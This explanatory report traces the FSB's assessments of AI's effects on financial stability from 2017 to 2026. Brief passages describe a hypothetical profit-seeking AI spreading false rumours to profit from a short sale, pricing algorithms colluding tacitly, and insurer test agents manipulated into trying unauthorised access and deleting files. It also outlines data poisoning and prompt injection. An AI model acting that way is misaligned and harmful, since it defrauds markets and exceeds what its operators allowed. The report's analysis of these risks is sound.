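Banks hold capital to absorb losses and liquid assets to meet withdrawals. Both are costly, so banks try to hold no more than they need, and the FSB thought AI could make them much better at this. Without breaking any rules, banks could then keep smaller liquidity buffers, borrow more relative to their capital, and use more short-term funding for long-term loans.

Suppose a bank has $50 billion of risk-weighted assets and must hold capital worth 10 per cent of that, or $5 billion. If an algorithm cuts the risk-weighted figure by 10 per cent, the bank needs only $4.5 billion. This is harmless if the bank has become safer. But risk weights are approximations, and an algorithm that searches for the lowest requirement will tend to find assets whose risk the rules underestimate. A loss of $4.7 billion, which the bank could have survived before, would then wipe out its capital.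 The danger to the system comes from many banks doing this at once, since they would all have less capital to absorb a shock and might have to sell similar assets at the same time.

The FSB expected regulators to rely more on capital rules that banks cannot optimise, such as a limit on total borrowing regardless of risk weights. Banks can find ways around that limit too, though. The FSB also warned that firms might become better at gaming the rules if they adopted AI and machine learning and the authorities did not.

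There is little later evidence on this danger. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, citing a European Banking Authority consultation, reported that some firms used or planned to use machine learning to estimate the probability of default, which can feed into capital requirements. The models were hard to explain, which is a danger in itself, and this was still preventing full-scale adoption. These findings don't show whether AI has reduced banks' buffers.

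### How AI could make the system safer

The FSB also described how AI could make the system more stable. If automated advisers tailor portfolios to each client, and hedge funds use machine learning to look for profits unrelated to their rivals', trades should become less alike. The June 2017 FinTech report had found no evidence that automated advisers' portfolios were converging. But the FSB expected more diversity only "under benign assumptions", and recognised that a successful strategy attracts imitators until its profits become related to everyone else's.

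Faster analysis could also correct mispriced assets before a bubble grows large. It did so in Ross and colleagues' simulation when the information was accurate. Banks might detect fraud and bad loans earlier, and higher profits could help them build capital if they didn't pay the money out. New lending platforms could reduce companies' reliance on banks and spread the risk of default among more investors.

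The FSB wrote that greater interconnectedness could absorb shocks "up to a point", because linked firms share losses, but that beyond that point it could spread them. If a hundred firms share a $1 billion loss equally, each loses $10 million and probably survives, but a $100 billion loss would cost each firm $1 billion, and many could fail together.

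## What did the report conclude, and how was it received?

The FSB concluded that AI and machine learning "show substantial promise if their specific risks are properly managed". It did not estimate the size of the benefits or risks, and it called its analysis partial. It expected that many of the changes AI brought to finance would not materially affect financial stability. It published the report anyway so that authorities would think about the effects before they happened.

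### What the FSB asked for

The FSB wanted firms to test their tools properly, train them on unbiased data and collect feedback on how they performed. It also asked for sound governance and auditable models. Risk managers, internal auditors and directors, as well as the staff who ran a model, needed to be able to control its use. If only the traders who earn bonuses from a model understand it, nobody without a stake in its profits can judge when to turn it off.

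Firms told the drafters that people with the necessary skills were hard to find. The FSB thought supervisors might also lack staff with those skills. Banks and supervisors presumably compete for the same specialists, and banks can usually pay more.

The report set no standards and proposed no rules. The FSB knew of no international standards devoted to AI in finance, but it pointed to existing rules that covered parts of the subject. The European Union's MiFID II rules for securities markets, due to take effect in early 2018, would require firms to develop trading algorithms through a robust process. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banking supervision, expected banks to be able to document a model's theory, main assumptions, data and calculations. A bank may struggle to identify the assumptions in a trained neural network, even though it can document the data and code behind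 it.

The FSB also thought some rules might hinder the use of helpful tools. MiFID II requires firms to report certain events. A firm that let an algorithm decide which events to report would still face action over any it missed, even if the algorithm was good at finding what regulators needed to know. Firms therefore have a reason to keep reporting everything that might count, which leaves regulators with more data to search.

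Cross-border supervision was another concern, because a few countries developed most of the technology while firms anywhere could adopt it. If a Brazilian bank uses a model from a Californian company, Brazil's central bank can question the bank but may have no power over the developer.

The FSB called for a "societal discussion" about insurance. Suppose a thousand customers each pay $500 a year, which covers $500,000 of claims. A model then identifies a hundred people who will account for half of the claims. An insurer that prices accurately would charge each of them $2,500 and everyone else about $278, and some of the hundred could no longer afford cover. The FSB gave the example of people with a genetic predisposition to a disease. Better testing can't resolve this, because the model's predictions are already accurate. People have to decide how much risk they want to share and what information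 insurers may use.

The FSB ended the report by saying that it would be important to keep monitoring AI and to update the assessment, but it set no date for the update.

### Reception in 2017

The news coverage stressed the dangers more than the FSB had. City A.M.'s *Risks of artificial intelligence on financial markets must be monitored* began with a warning from "the world's top central bankers" that AI could threaten financial stability, though it later described the potential benefits as considerable. The FSB had written that AI suppliers might escape supervision where financial firms relied on them for critical functions and where outsourcing rules were missing or misunderstood. City A.M. quoted this but replaced the conditions with an ellipsis, which made the gap in supervision look more general.

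The trade press had a similar emphasis. Nikolova's *Financial Stability Board voices concerns over AI "black boxes"* called opaque decision-making one of the biggest risks, although the FSB had not ranked them. It mentioned the advantages of AI in half a sentence. It also repeated the warning that traders might adopt similar strategies and amplify shocks, but left out the FSB's statement that it had no evidence of this so far.

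Industry bodies published more balanced summaries. The American Bankers Association's magazine, ABA Banking Journal, covered both benefits and risks in *Basel Report Analyzes Risk Factors of AI, Machine Learning in Finance* (2017). But it quoted one of the report's weakest warnings, that AI tools might communicate in ways people can't understand. The FSB's only support for this was recent publicity about two Facebook chatbots, and the newspaper article it cited described their behaviour in its headline as "more normal than people think". FIA MarketVoice (2017), a futures industry publication, highlighted the more practical warning that firms had trained many models on data from calm markets.

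The law firm McCarthy Tétrault gave a longer account in *Financial Stability Board Releases Report on Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), with a section on legal and ethical issues, but misread two points. By "training", the FSB meant training the tools on data, but the article explains it as teaching users to understand the technology. The FSB was also concerned that firms would use new sources of data and become exposed to things that had not affected them before, whereas the article attributes these new dependencies to firms being unable to use such sources.

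All of these pieces summarised the report, and none disputed its analysis. The Bank of Canada took one point further in its *Financial System Review* of November 2017, which McCarthy Tétrault quoted. Like the FSB, it expected a few large technology firms to dominate the supply of AI and cloud services. It added that suppliers' spending to prevent disruptions "can be considered a public good". When a cloud company prevents an outage, the customers of every bank that uses it benefit, but the company can't charge them all for this. It may therefore spend less on prevention than would be best for everyone, which gives regulators a reason to intervene even if each bank has negotiated a sensible contract. The Bank of Canada's agreement with the FSB is weak independent support, because one of its senior officials, Carolyn Wilkins, had led the FSB's FinTech report that June.

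Researchers later examined the FSB's concern about firms using similar models, and the FSB cited two of their papers in 2024. Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that models trained on similar data are more likely to make correlated predictions. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2022), by Jon Danielsson and colleagues, supports the point that regulation can also make models alike. If every supervisor expects banks to test their models against the same past crises, the banks may produce similar estimates of risk and cut lending at the same time. Some of the testing and oversight that the FSB recommended in 2017 could therefore make individual banks safer but the financial system less diverse.

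### The 2024 update

The FSB published its update on 14 November 2024. The Financial Stability Board (2024) said it revisited the 2017 report because AI had become more widely adopted and its uses more varied. It named four main vulnerabilities, three of which correspond closely to warnings from 2017.

| Warning in 2017 | Vulnerability in 2024 | Main additions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few suppliers | Third-party dependencies and supplier concentration | Specialised chips, cloud services and ready-trained models |
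| Shared data and models | Market correlations | Language models trained on much of the same web text |
| Decisions nobody can explain | Model risk, data quality and governance | Undisclosed training data, and false answers that sound confident |
| Cyber risk, mentioned briefly | Cyber risk | Attackers' use of generative AI, and attacks on AI models |
| Thinner buffers | Not among the four | None |

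In December 2023, the FSB also published a toolkit to help firms and authorities decide which outside services are critical and manage their dependence on them.

In 2017 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had described algorithms that traded on false news. Its 2024 report raised new dangers, including the use of AI to produce false news. The FSB cited a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, which appeared to move share prices briefly in May 2023. A convincing fake picture of customers queuing outside a bank could do more damage, because depositors who believe it have a reason to withdraw their own money.

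The FSB also discussed "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that do not work as intended or within legal and regulatory standards. It gave the hypothetical example of a system told to maximise profit that spreads false rumours about a bank while betting against the bank's shares. If the system borrowed shares and sold them at $50, and the rumours pushed the price down to $30, it could buy the shares back, return them and keep $20 on each. Its instructions did not mention a bank run, and it is difficult to list every forbidden method in advance. The FSB cited studies of pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating with each other as evidence of actual misbehaviour.

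In 2017 the FSB could not say whether AI would make finance more concentrated, and in 2024 it still found no clear evidence. It said the answer might depend on whether most of AI's value comes from expensive custom-built systems, which would favor large banks, or from cheap products that anyone can buy, which may help smaller banks compete.

The shortage of skills also persisted, with most of the 64 financial regulators in a survey the FSB cited saying they lacked skills in data science and essential computing. The FSB judged that existing rules covered many of the vulnerabilities, and asked authorities to collect better data, improve their own expertise and check whether the rules were sufficient. As in 2017, it proposed no new standard.

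The Financial Stability Board (FSB) returned to the shortage of data in October 2025. It found that authorities' efforts to monitor AI were "still at an early stage", partly because they lacked data and common definitions (FSB, 2025). It proposed indicators for authorities to use and offered to help them agree on definitions.

### Twelve practices for firms

In 2026 the FSB began to give firms more detailed advice. Its consultation report of 10 June, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), contained 12 practices. The FSB asked respondents whether these were flexible enough for newer kinds of AI and invited more case studies, particularly from firms other than banks.

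The Financial Stability Board (2026) listed respondents including banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain, insurers' groups, AI companies and at least one private individual. In its letter of 21 July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed the consultation and praised the FSB's leadership. It sent a copy to John Schindler, the FSB's Secretary General, who had led the 2017 team.

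The practices are voluntary. Orrick (2026), a law firm, noted that the FSB did not intend them as an international standard but strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them. According to another law firm, Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), they bring together what major regulators already expect and are likely to influence supervision. Skadden advised firms to keep a central inventory of their AI systems. Most banks would rather keep one than explain its absence to a bank examiner, who can ask about it even if no law requires it.

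The FSB published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that this version still had 12 practices, four on running the whole organisation and eight on managing an AI system from selection through use. After the consultation, the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

Several of the 2026 practices make the general advice of 2017 specific enough for a firm to act on. In 2017 the FSB observed that firms might overlook a model's opacity if the model performed well. Under the 2026 practices, firms should favour explainable models where appropriate and add controls where they use opaque ones. A lender might, for example, let an opaque model approve small loans but require a person to approve large ones. Firms should also match the amount of human supervision to a system's risk, complexity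 and autonomy.

Autonomy mattered much less in 2017, when a typical model produced a score or a price and a person or a separate program acted on it. DIGIT describes a case study from the final version in which a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. Because the insurer found the problem in testing, the case gives little evidence of how often agents do this in ordinary use, but it is a good reason to test agents before using them.

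The 12 practices mostly cover what a single firm should do. They include considering how concentrated the firm's suppliers are, but none, as DIGIT lists them, involves checking whether competitors use the same model. Firms could therefore follow every practice and still all rely on one model. Only an authority that can see many firms at once can notice this, which makes the slow progress on monitoring more serious.

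### Cyber risk

The FSB gave cyber risk little attention in the 2017 report. It wrote that AI could help firms detect attacks, that criminals might exploit the predictable behaviour of trading algorithms to manipulate prices, and that firms should follow cybersecurity protocols. In its warning about suppliers, the FSB referred more generally to disruption and insolvency and did not name cyber attacks, although the Bank of Canada did so in the same month.

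The FSB had already made cyber risk one of the three priorities in its FinTech report that June. But the November report was about financial firms' own use of AI. An analysis of how banks use AI will tend to miss that a criminal can use AI to attack a bank that has never used it.

By 2024 the Financial Stability Board had made cyber risk one of the four main vulnerabilities it identified. It warned that generative AI could help less skilled criminals write malicious software and impersonate people, and cited research in which language models hacked websites on their own. It also described attacks on the models themselves. In "data poisoning", an attacker tampers with a model's training data, for instance so that a fraud detector learns to ignore a certain kind of payment. In "prompt injection", an attacker gives a language model instructions that make it reveal confidential information.

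The FSB cited a survey of central banks' cybersecurity experts, most of whom expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks for security. But the FSB thought attackers might gain more in the short run, because banks were adopting the technology cautiously and criminals had no reason to be careful.

Official concern grew quickly in 2026. The law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, partly attributed this to the AI company Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos system. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026). These ratings are officials' judgments and do not measure losses.

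The change happened because the newest models could do much more of an attacker's work. According to *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, frontier models (the most capable ones) can find critical weaknesses in software, write programs that exploit them and carry out complex attacks in several steps without human help. If a model can do in a day what takes a skilled team a month, attackers no longer have to choose a few targets and can try every bank that runs the vulnerable software before most of them have fixed it. The same models can help banks find the weaknesses first, so the outcome depends partly on how quickly banks can fix them.

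On 31 August 2026 the FSB published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey considered the possible effect of frontier AI on cyber risk "the most immediate concern to the financial system", according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The FSB said he asked authorities to support the safe release and deployment of models, and asked financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could withstand and recover from an attack. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey had warned that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

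The 12 practices meet only part of this request. One covers cybersecurity, but Orrick pointed out that the FSB had not developed the June draft to address the risks of frontier models, even though some of the practices would help. AI companies and governments control the release of those models, and a bank can follow all 12 practices without affecting their decisions.

The letter also treated investment in AI as a possible source of instability. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction. A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026) lists high valuations of AI-related assets among the reasons, and the FSB said growing use of borrowed money could make a fall worse. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of their own money and $50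 of borrowed money loses 60 per cent of their own money if the shares fall by 30 per cent. They may then have to sell to repay the lender, which pushes prices down further. In 2017 the FSB had mentioned investment in AI only as a benefit, because it would add to economic growth.
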